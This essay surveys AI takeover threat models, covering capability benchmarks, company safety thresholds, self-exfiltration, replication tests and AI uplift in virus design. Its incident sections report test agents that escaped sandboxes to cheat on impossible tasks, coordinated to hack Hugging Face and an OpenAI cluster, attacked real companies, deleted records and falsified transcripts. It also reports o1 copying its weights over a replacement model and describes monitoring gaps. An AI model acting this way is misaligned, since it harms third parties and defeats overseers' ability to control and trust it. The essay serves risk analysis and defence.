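When they launched the site, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory said that nobody knew how the latest models scored on many leading benchmarks. RepliBench, a test of abilities relevant to replication, had not had a new run for almost a year. They said that existential threat models had received little serious academic attention, that nobody knew exactly how capable an AI would have to be in each scenario, and that it was not always clear how to measure this. The site warns that some experts may disagree about how likely the scenarios are, and one of its makers confirmed in the comments that a score of 100%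 does not mean a takeover.

An exchange in the same comments shows how much a model's score depends on where the danger level is set. One of the site's measures, taken from the evaluation group METR, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in hours of a human expert's work. The site originally treated eight hours as 100%. Thomas Kwa objected that METR's own working lower bound for takeover was 40 hours, though he then softened this to an initial guess at a warning threshold and said he didn't know the exact reasoning behind it. Within a week the site had switched to 40 hours, which would have lowered the score of a model that could manage four-hour tasks from 50% to 10%.

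### How capabilities combine

A set of capabilities is sufficient for an outcome if a system that has all of them can bring the outcome about. A capability is necessary if no set without it is sufficient. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a takeover requires

planning AND (hacking OR persuasion)

Suppose an AI system could take over if it could plan and either hack or persuade people, but not otherwise. Planning is then necessary but not sufficient, and hacking is neither. Yet a system that could plan but not persuade would become dangerous as soon as it learned to hack. If it could already plan and persuade, learning to hack would make no difference to whether it could take over. So how dangerous a capability is depends on what else the system can do.

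TakeOverBench has the same structure on a larger scale. Each scenario needs everything on its list, but any one scenario would be enough for a takeover. Defenders can therefore stop a scenario by blocking a single requirement, but they have to stop every scenario. Keeping AI systems bad at long-term planning would block three of the four scenarios. It might not block the fourth, self-improvement, and an AI that improved itself could learn to plan.

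Real capabilities also come in degrees, so they interact in less obvious ways. Leike points out that better security makes it harder for a model to escape, but also means that any model that does escape will be more capable and likely to do more harm. Security is still useful, since it delays escapes and probably prevents many of them. But because it affects both the chance of an escape and the damage from one, we shouldn't estimate the two separately and then multiply them.

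Whether a set of capabilities is enough to make an AI system an existential danger also depends on the world's defences, as Sotala argued. Karnofsky notes that restricting access to key materials and technologies, such as DNA synthesis, might keep the risk from AI advice on biological weapons low.

### The roles of the usual four

Some capabilities do harm directly, while others, such as self-exfiltration, put a system in a position to do harm. A system that copies itself to another computer injures nobody by doing so, but its developer can no longer switch it off. Self-exfiltration matters much less when people are misusing the system, because they already want it to keep running, and it is irrelevant for models whose developers have published the weights.

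Virus design is the only one of the four capabilities with an obvious connection to mass death, and it could do that harm directly. A human attacker could use it even if the AI had no goals and never escaped. An AI acting for itself would also need a way to get physical work done, which means more capabilities, more access or human helpers.

An AI system could use persuasion to escape by winning over an employee, or to recruit people to do what it can't do itself, so persuasion can substitute for both hacking and physical ability. Persuasion could also do the harm directly if an AI, or the people directing it, used it to gain lasting political control. This range of uses is a good reason to have persuasion on the list, but it also makes the threat hard to define, since persuading one engineer is a very different task from persuading an electorate.

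The ability to do AI research matters mainly because it could produce the other capabilities. Karnofsky worries that automated research could quickly lead to AI vastly better than humans at weapons development, hacking and persuasion. This concern is a version of the classic argument about superintelligence.

A system with all four capabilities on the short list could escape, kill people, find helpers and improve itself, but the list leaves out the planning and strategy it would need to combine them. The system would also need situational awareness to know what it was escaping from, and probably deception to hide its intentions until it was ready. Deception and persuasion are separate capabilities, because a system can hide what it is doing without convincing anyone of anything and, as Leike notes, might persuade people without systematically lying to them.

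Hacking is the strangest omission, since all three lists above include it. One might count it as part of self-exfiltration, but it could also do serious harm on its own, for example by disabling power and water plants.

None of these lists, even the list of nine, includes the ability to keep an industrial economy running without people, which an AI might need to outlive humanity. Karnofsky explicitly pictures AI systems that work through a computer, like a remote worker, a sensible scope for near-term tests.

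### Company thresholds and the EU code

AI companies and regulators also have lists, and reaching a capability threshold in theirs is supposed to lead to stronger safeguards. The table shows what their frameworks cover as of December 2026.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Two thresholds | Tracked | Yes | Yes |
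| Cyber | No threshold | Tracked | Yes | Yes |
| AI research | Yes | Tracked | Yes | Under loss of control |
| Replication | No separate threshold | Research category | No separate category | Under loss of control |
| Manipulation | No threshold | Dropped in 2025 | Yes, since 2025 | Yes |

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, has four thresholds, two of which are about chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns help for people with basic technical training. The higher one is met if a model could replace the experts, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. This requires top human performance in one field, but the model doesn't have to be good at anything else.

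Another threshold covers research in fields where fast progress could upset the global balance of power, though for now Anthropic tests only AI research. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, or looks likely to, and automated research is a plausible cause. For example, if models normally gained a factor of 9 a year in "effective scale" (computing power multiplied by efficiency), doubling the speed would mean gaining a factor of 81 a year.

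Anthropic's remaining threshold, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, comes closest in these frameworks to describing a dangerous combination. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge. It applies if such a system could plausibly carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raised the odds of a later global catastrophe. None of the system's abilities has to be exceptional, because much of the danger comes from the access and trust it has been given.

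OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Autonomous replication is only in a "research category" for risks that OpenAI understands less well or can't yet test properly. According to The Decoder, OpenAI considers a capability relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

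OpenAI may soon replace this framework. The company announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version of the framework was coming. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considers the original, written largely in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously.

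OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers the four risks that developers have to assess under the EU code of practice: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The framework sets three tiers of capability for each risk except manipulation. It counts a harm as severe if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, a threshold even further from extinction than Karnofsky's.

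The top tier for loss of control is very different from Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI. A model reaches the top tier only if it outperforms the most expert humans at most complex projects, can work on its own for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control. Such a model would be much closer to superintelligence than to a system with a few expert-level capabilities. Anthropic, by contrast, treats a moderately capable system in the wrong position as a serious risk. The two companies seem to have different threat models, and neither document explains in any detail why its level is the right one.

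### Why the companies disagree about persuasion

OpenAI stopped specifically evaluating its models' persuasive abilities in April 2025. Recent models had already reached the "medium" risk level for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the new framework as a whole. Some praised its clearer risk categories, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risks.

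In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold to its *Frontier Safety Framework* for models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations for this, including some with human participants. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, still includes the category.

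OpenAI gives its reasoning most clearly in the 2026 governance framework, where it says that many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, are best handled by measures like monitoring how people use a model after release, not by testing the model beforehand. This is reasonable for propaganda campaigns, which may leave traces because they need a lot of output and an audience. But it is a poor way to handle the risk, which Karnofsky mentions, that an AI could persuade a company's own employees to bypass its safeguards, because that could happen before release and might only have to work once.

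### The objection that the lists rest on judgement

The lists agree on a lot, but they are far from independent, and their agreement may largely show that the same ideas have circulated among the same people, not that the lists are right. People at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic helped write the list of nine, Leike worked at OpenAI, and TakeOverBench started from the list of nine. Karnofsky consulted company teams and government institutes that were working on the same thresholds, and he discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president. The influence extends to the law, since GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for AI regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

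The lists also weren't derived from worked-out threat models. Karnofsky observed in 2024 that companies had published their thresholds without explaining how they chose them. He based his own tripwires on conversations with experts and rough estimates of damage, and said that threat modelling had not yet led to an in-depth public report for any of them. He thinks companies should act on educated guesses anyway, because they aren't waiting for better analysis before they build more capable systems. That seems right as a policy for safeguards, but educated guesses are a much weaker basis for claiming that a particular set of capabilities would be enough to end human control.

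The need for tests probably also skews the lists toward capabilities that are easy to measure. OpenAI requires a risk to be measurable, and Karnofsky chose his persuasion tripwire partly because it was easy to turn into an experiment. This makes sense for a list that developers have to use, but skill at strategy or at coordinating with other AIs could be just as important in a takeover and much harder to score.

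The Existential Risk Observatory, the research group MIT FutureTech and the non-profit Future of Life Institute have started a review, *Solving the Right Problem*, to address the lack of worked-out threat models. It is collecting existing accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, along with schemes for classifying them. The organisers have searched academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and are asking experts for anything the search missed. The review only accepts documents that develop a threat model or a classification scheme, so a paper that only cites other people's scenarios doesn't count.

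The review is the first stage of a longer project that aims at consensus among researchers. One of TakeOverBench's makers said at its launch that the next steps are to work out how capable an AI would have to be in each scenario, check whether existing benchmarks can measure that, and build new ones if they can't. The review could show whether the capabilities people keep listing are the ones that detailed scenarios require. Consensus would not prove that any scenario could happen, especially if most of the researchers start from the same few papers.

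## Self-exfiltration

An AI system self-exfiltrates if it copies its own weights to a computer its developer doesn't control. Leike singles this out in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* because the developer can then no longer reliably stop the model. The developer can ask the hardware's owner to stop it, but the owner might not reply or might refuse. The developer also can no longer replace every running copy with a retrained version.

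A model might escape because of its own misaligned goals, or because someone inside or outside the company told it to. Leike points out that the ability to escape changes what a developer has to show, even if the model never uses it. Good security is enough as long as the model can't escape, but once it can, the developer needs evidence that it wouldn't seriously try. That propensity is much harder to test.

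How skilled a model must be to exfiltrate itself depends on the defences it faces, as with Sotala's crucial capabilities. This makes it hard to judge premise 2, that top human performance is enough, separately from premise 5, that existing defences would fail. It is also why Leike recommends that companies measure a model's abilities against the defences protecting their own weights.

### Escapes that leave the weights behind

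People often use "escape" for events in which the weights never move. The Center for AI Safety's summer 2026 newsletter *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, for example, is about agents that reached the internet from test environments. Developers usually test an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer that carries out the agent's commands. The weights are normally on other machines, which run the model and send its commands to the sandbox. An agent can therefore get out of its sandbox while its weights stay where they are, and the developer can still stop it by switching off the machines that run the model.

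People can also steal a model's weights. Theft requires no ability or intention on the model's part, and the thieves decide what to do with the model. A spy who wants a rival's technology has good reason to keep the stolen model under control. Many defences work against both theft and self-exfiltration, although a company that worries only about outsiders may not be watching its own AI agents.

In autonomous replication, an AI system obtains computing power and runs more copies of itself without human help. This is a step beyond self-exfiltration, because copied weights do nothing until someone or something runs them. An agent can also replicate without escaping if its developer has published the weights.

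*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking into other people's systems, breaking out of a test environment, full escape, and infiltration by an AI insider. By October 2026, AI agents had done the first two. Sourbut described full escape and infiltration as hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

### Tests of replication

The best-known test of these abilities is RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published in April 2025. RepliBench groups what a model would have to do to replicate into four areas: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of the weights, running them on new computers, and keeping the copies going. It tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families.

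The best of the five models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 of the 20 when AISI counted only the hardest version of each task. The models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. AISI concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but that they could already do many of the tasks involved and were improving quickly. In December 2025 it reported that two leading models had success rates above 60% on its self-replication tests, though it still thought a real attempt was unlikely to work.

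The RepliBench scores can make models look more reliable than they are, because AISI counted a task as solved if any one of ten attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds at a task only 7% of the time has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Counting any success is a sensible way to look for early signs of an ability, but a model trying to escape might not get ten attempts, since a failed one could alert its developer.

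METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* assessed the risk of AI replication at real companies rather than on test tasks. It examined whether agents running on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which copies of a model run without the company's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make it very robust against people actively trying to shut it down. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, the tester METR placed inside Anthropic found the models "comically bad" at key parts of the process and unable to cause meaningful damage for now.

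A rogue deployment on the company's own computers isn't self-exfiltration, since the weights stay on hardware the company can switch off. But it is a form of replication, and it removes a safeguard because the developer no longer knows which copies are running. METR's conclusion is about the models of early 2026, and by July a newer OpenAI model was doing things those models had not done.

### Why passing the parts isn't passing the whole

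A model that can do each part of a job separately may still fail at the whole job. Suppose an escape took ten steps and a model had a 90% chance of completing each. If the steps were independent and the model had one attempt at each, it would complete all ten about 35% of the time.

Real attempts don't follow this formula exactly. A model will do better than it predicts if it can retry failed steps unnoticed, and worse if its first mistake sets off an alarm. The steps also aren't independent, because the same weakness, such as losing track of a long plan, can make several of them fail. RepliBench relies on guesses about which steps matter, so a model might fail at a step it leaves out or succeed by a route it doesn't cover. Testing the tasks separately also doesn't measure whether a model would decide to do them, in a sensible order, unprompted.

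*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, shows a gap of this kind in hacking. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short, well-defined challenges at least once. In longer scenarios, where it had to plan and recover from its own failures, its average success rate was 59%, though an average is a stricter measure than solving a challenge at least once. On real software and hardware, it solved 39% of the challenges Irregular rated hard and none of those rated elite. The gap may not last, since the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 27% in the long scenarios and solved 17% of the hard challenges.

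### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards, in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got onto the internet, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and obtained limited private data. They then gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, a group of linked computers that supported the company's sandboxes. Most of the agents responsible ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

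Staff from METR and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. They had misunderstood the scoring, and OpenAI found that their efforts did not improve their results.

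Together the agents reached milestones that METR thinks none of them could have reached alone. They divided up the work, and some ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the others. A test of self-exfiltration that runs one agent at a time would therefore miss what hundreds can do together. However, OpenAI quotes several agents that recognised the attack as unethical and left.

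OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says its models can now find and exploit weaknesses across multiple computer systems if safeguards are insufficient. When OpenAI later reran the test and added the instructions and software that surround the models in ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This result is reassuring about ordinary use but less so about self-exfiltration, because the models with the most opportunity to reach their own weights run inside the company, where developers often test them with fewer safeguards.

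### Other incidents and the hardest simulated network

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during hacking tests. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open. The models therefore did not have to escape the test environment to break into other people's systems.

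In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model stopped its attack after it identified the systems as real, but when Anthropic reran that situation from various points, the model usually continued the attack.

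Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal anything. It still considers the behaviour misaligned, because the models explained away evidence that their targets were real and recklessly kept going. We can therefore learn a good deal from these incidents about hacking ability and carelessness, but almost nothing about whether a model would try to escape. In August, AISI reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given it internet access, so this wasn't a breakout either.

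On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of a more controlled test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where people or AI systems practise attacks. This one imitated a well-protected company, and its builders had not deliberately planted any way in. Both OpenAI models took it over without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research while doing so. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. No model had beaten even AISI's small, weakly defended test network until April 2026.

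Several conditions limit this result. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended, and nobody was defending the network. AISI has said that its ranges lack defensive tools and don't penalise a model for setting off alerts. A company guarding its most valuable weights should have people watching and alarms that stop an attack partway through.

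The comparison with July also shows that such a test can understate what a model might do. GPT-5.6 Sol never beat the range, yet agents running on it took part in the real attack on Hugging Face, where they could work with the more capable research model and build on other agents' discoveries. A model's failure when tested alone is therefore weak evidence that it would be harmless when working with other agents.

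### Whether any weights have left

As of early December 2026, no developer has publicly reported that a model copied its own weights out of the developer's control. After the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the internal research model's weights and said the model had been "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI could therefore still switch off the copy it held.

OpenAI does not state outright in its summary of the incident that no other copy exists. METR's investigation doesn't settle the question either, because it did not cover the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, when the agents came closest to the company's internal systems.

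The blog post *But have the weights left the server* demanded that OpenAI prove that no copy of its model was running elsewhere, and that developers do the same whenever an agent leaves its sandbox. The author didn't think an escape was likely, but argued that outsiders shouldn't have to rely on that impression. Several commenters called the demand unfounded because they saw no sign of a breach involving weights and thought developers probably keep weights on separate, much more secure machines. One admitted that this separation was a guess.

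The commenters are probably right that no weights were exfiltrated. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, which didn't require taking their weights, and getting into a research cluster falls far short of copying a large and closely guarded file. But the author is right about the burden of proof. METR warns that its data missed a small part of the agents' activity, and that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. To be confident that no weights were exfiltrated, outsiders need evidence from the machines that hold them, and no developer has published any.

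Some older evidence suggests that models may try to exfiltrate themselves. In *OpenAI o1 System Card*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes a description of a staged test in which OpenAI's o1 model found memos saying that it was misaligned and that a new model would replace it. In 2% of cases, o1 tried to copy what it took to be its weights over the new model. The files were fake, so the test measured o1's propensity to try and doesn't show that it could have exfiltrated its real weights.

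### Size and cost

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte. If its developer allowed only ten gigabytes a day to leave the machines that hold it, a full copy would take 100 days to get out, which is plenty of time for someone to notice. One commenter on *But have the weights left the server* says that AI companies use such limits.

But a terabyte fits on an ordinary hard drive, and large companies move far more than that every day. A model's size makes a good defence easier to build, but it is an obstacle only if the developer sets strict limits on data transfers and enforces them.

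Running the model is also expensive, because large models need many specialised chips. An escaped model would have to rent them, steal time on them, or persuade somebody to provide them. In the incident with the software repository, Claude Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a phone number and failed to get any. The lack of money didn't stop it from finishing the job, but a phone number costs very little compared with running a large model for months.

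Leike suggests that an escaped model could pay its bills through crime. This seems plausible for a small number of copies, since many people with ordinary skills pay for cloud computing with money they earn online. It is less clear that a model could pay for the enormous number of copies that some takeover arguments rely on, especially if it had to stay hidden.

### Detection

An escape might fail because somebody notices it, but the record from 2026 is not encouraging. OpenAI's own timeline confirms the headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission, but the people who later handled the incident didn't know how serious this was. By 11 July, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before the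 OpenAI alert that led to the discovery of what its agents had done.

Anthropic was also slow to identify the earliest of its four incidents, which happened in January 2026. The company found it in August, while collecting records for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

Both companies have better tools than these delays suggest. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company had such monitors in July but wasn't running them on these tests. It now requires them for all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. After the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic says its new blocking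 monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents, although another of its monitoring systems would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5.

So the failures in 2026 came largely from not using existing tools everywhere and not acting on what those tools found. Such failures are easier to fix than a lack of any method, but they are common in large organisations, and an escape might only have to work once. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI capabilities. The Center for AI Safety expects that making computer security good enough for robust containment will take years.

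### Shutdown after an escape

People could still act against a model that had escaped. Cloud companies can close accounts, banks can freeze payments, and police can seize machines. METR's finding that rogue deployments would not survive a determined effort to shut them down offers some support for this. But METR studied deployments inside AI companies, which own the hardware and can inspect it. Anyone trying to shut down an escaped model would need cooperation from many hardware owners in many countries, and might still miss a copy.

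That matters less if the copy soon falls behind newer models, as Leike expected, because defenders would then have stronger AI. To keep up, the copy would need a great many chips and world-class skill in AI research. This argument is good as long as the escaped model can't improve itself much and its developer keeps making progress. It is weaker if the world responds to the escape by halting AI development, though one commenter on *But have the weights left the server* worried that escaped models would make a halt impossible.

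Obsolescence also does not protect against harm that an escaped model could do quickly. An outdated model that lives off fraud is a lasting nuisance, but people can improve their defences against it over the years. A model capable of causing mass death within weeks of its escape could do so before it became outdated.

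## Virus design

Engineered pandemics appear in most lists of AI dangers because a pathogen that passes from person to person spreads by itself. Doing a hundred times as much damage with bombs takes roughly a hundred times as many bombs. But if each case of an infection causes two more and nothing slows it down, a single case leads to about a million new ones in the 20th round of transmission, without further effort from whoever released it. So a small group could in principle do worldwide harm, which otherwise takes the resources of a state.

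Immunity, vaccines and people staying at home all slow epidemics. Whether any pandemic could cause human extinction is a separate question. An attacker can't aim an epidemic or reliably protect their own side from it, which gives most groups a strong reason not to start one.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the risk of a deliberate pandemic depends on how many people have the skills to cause one, how many of those people want to, and how severe it would be. They think the risk has been low because only a few hundred virologists from top programmes had the skills, and none was inclined to misuse them. If language models gave the same skills to hundreds of millions of people, the probability of a deliberate release would rise by orders of magnitude.

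This argument requires only that an AI give many people the skills of the best virologists, not that it surpass them. But it assumes that access to a model is about as good as a virologist's training. Whether that is true depends on what the model can do and what its users still have to do themselves.

### What "virus design" covers

People use "virus design" for at least four different things:

- *knowledge of virology*: knowing how viruses work and what scientists have published about them
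- *help with laboratory problems*: working out why an experiment went wrong and what to do about it
- *genome design*: using a computer to write a genetic sequence that might work as a virus
- *physical production*: making the actual virus in a laboratory

An AI system can have the knowledge to design a virus's genome, and can design it, without physical help from people. It can also give laboratory advice, but someone has to run the experiments, report the results accurately and follow the advice. Producing the virus requires people, or automated equipment that someone has let the system control.

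In public arguments, people often confuse knowing virology, designing a virus and making one. They may treat a model that answers virology questions better than virologists as evidence that AI can design a virus, or a program that designs a working genome as evidence that AI can make one. AI Frontiers expressed alarm about models' skills in April 2025 but acknowledged that no freely available language model could create and release a lethal virus by itself for a user with no expertise.

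### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known evidence is about knowledge and laboratory advice. In April 2025, researchers mainly from SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). It has 322 questions, many with images, developed with 57 expert virologists. A typical question is about what went wrong in an experiment or what to do next. The questions are meant to be hard to answer with a web search and to require the practical know-how that virologists pick up at work.

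Virologists also took the test, answering questions in their own specialities that they hadn't helped to write. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. They averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists on questions in their own fields. GPT-4o, an older model, did better than 53% of them.

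| Who took the test | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, on average | 22.1% | Center for AI Safety, April 2025 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 43.8% | Center for AI Safety, April 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | Anthropic, April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5, before release | 52.0% | SecureBio, April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | Anthropic, April 2026 |

The GPT-5.5 version scored higher than every virologist who had taken the test. SecureBio had seen that only once before, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scores in the table aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic gave its models search tools and reported the best result from several versions of each. Newer models have come out since, and in June 2026 SecureBio reported that scores across its biology tests were still rising.

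Experts scored low on a test of their own subject partly because of its format. Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and the person or model has to identify all the correct ones. If every question had five statements and mistakes about them were independent, the experts' score of 22.1% would mean judging about 74% of individual statements correctly, and o3's 43.8% would mean about 85%. So o3 was clearly better than the average virologist, but by less than the twofold difference in scores suggests.

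Models had a smaller advantage, or none, on other tests. AI Frontiers cites two tests on laboratory protocols that are not specific to viruses. Leading models scored 78% on the first, where experts averaged 79%, and 34% on the second, where experts averaged 38%. These figures are from April 2025, so the models have probably overtaken the experts since.

The VCT has nevertheless become something of a standard. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* uses it to track progress towards a scenario in which an AI takes over with weapons of mass destruction, because the major AI companies share this test. But Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that the VCT measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from beginning to end. A high score is good evidence that a model could be useful in a virology laboratory, but much weaker evidence that it could help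 someone without a laboratory, or without the ability to work in one, do anything dangerous.

### AI-designed bacteriophages

The main public result on genome design comes from a September 2025 preprint, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*. It reported the first working bacteriophage genomes designed by generative AI. Bacteriophages are viruses that infect only bacteria. Samuel King, a PhD student at Stanford University, developed the approach with colleagues, according to the trade publication Drug Target Review. They used Evo 1 and Evo 2, models that learn patterns in DNA much as a language model learns patterns in text.

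The team made nearly 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 were viable viruses, according to CAS, a scientific information service. A mixture of the new phages killed bacteria that had evolved resistance to the natural phage the team started from, while a comparable mixture of natural phages could not. This could be medically useful, since phages can sometimes treat infections when antibiotics fail.

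Using AI to design a whole working genome was a real advance, because a genome is much harder to design than a single protein. As McCarty explains in *AI-Designed Phages*, a protein is self-contained, whereas even the simplest genome has several genes that have to work together. Before this study, there was little evidence that AI could do this.

However, the result doesn't show that AI can design a virus that infects people. The models based their designs on an existing, working phage rather than inventing a new kind of virus. Most of the designs failed, and only laboratory work could show which ones. CAS adds that as genomes get longer, the number of designs people must build and test grows far faster than the cost of computing. Better software therefore makes design easier but leaves the laboratory work largely unchanged.

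The study is also relevant to premise 3, that one system could have all the dangerous capabilities. A genome model like Evo has no more general intelligence than AlphaFold. AI can therefore get better at designing genomes without any system becoming more capable overall, and the people who use a specialised model have to supply everything else.

That doesn't refute premise 3, because a general-purpose agent can use a specialised model as a tool. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, equipped with protein design software and working without human help, matched or beat skilled human operators at designing proteins for possible medicines. It produced strong candidates for 9 of 14 targets. The agent chose and ran the tools and recovered from failures, which is work that scientists normally do.

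General models are also learning to do some of the specialised work themselves. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how genetic changes affect the assembly of the outer shell of a simple virus used in gene therapy. The Mythos models, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, did better than sophisticated models built specifically for proteins. The test was modest, since Anthropic describes shell assembly as the simplest viral trait to predict in this context. But if such results extend to harder problems, one system might eventually do both the planning and the design without separate software.

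### Trials of uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI help than with other resources alone. Measuring it requires a comparison group, usually people who can search the internet but can't use a language model. The early studies were small, some with only 8 to 10 participants, according to Zhang and colleagues. Two much larger studies published in February 2026 reached very different results.

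Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and were assigned to work either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with access to AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

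The AI models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them. So on many problems, novices would have done better to submit the model's answer unchanged. The study wasn't blinded, and participants who knew they had AI may have tried harder, but this is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested people in the laboratory rather than on the computer. It randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with the developers' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together model the work of making a virus. The only human guidance they received was training in safety and in using AI.

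Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished all three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues also found no significant difference on any single task when they counted everyone who had started the trial.

With only nine successes in total, the trial could have detected only a very large effect, so it doesn't show that AI was useless. Its confidence interval runs from a completion rate with AI about a quarter of the rate without it to one 2.6 times as high. When Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. The most reasonable reading is that the models of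 mid-2025 gave novices modest help at best.

During the trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it was helping.

Trained biologists may be more worrying users than novices. In April 2026 Anthropic published two trials of Claude Mythos Preview involving biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons. In the first, participants had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan for a difficult task in virology. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible errors, any one of which would guarantee failure. The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used the earlier Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group's plans were also significantly better than those of six biologists who had only the internet.

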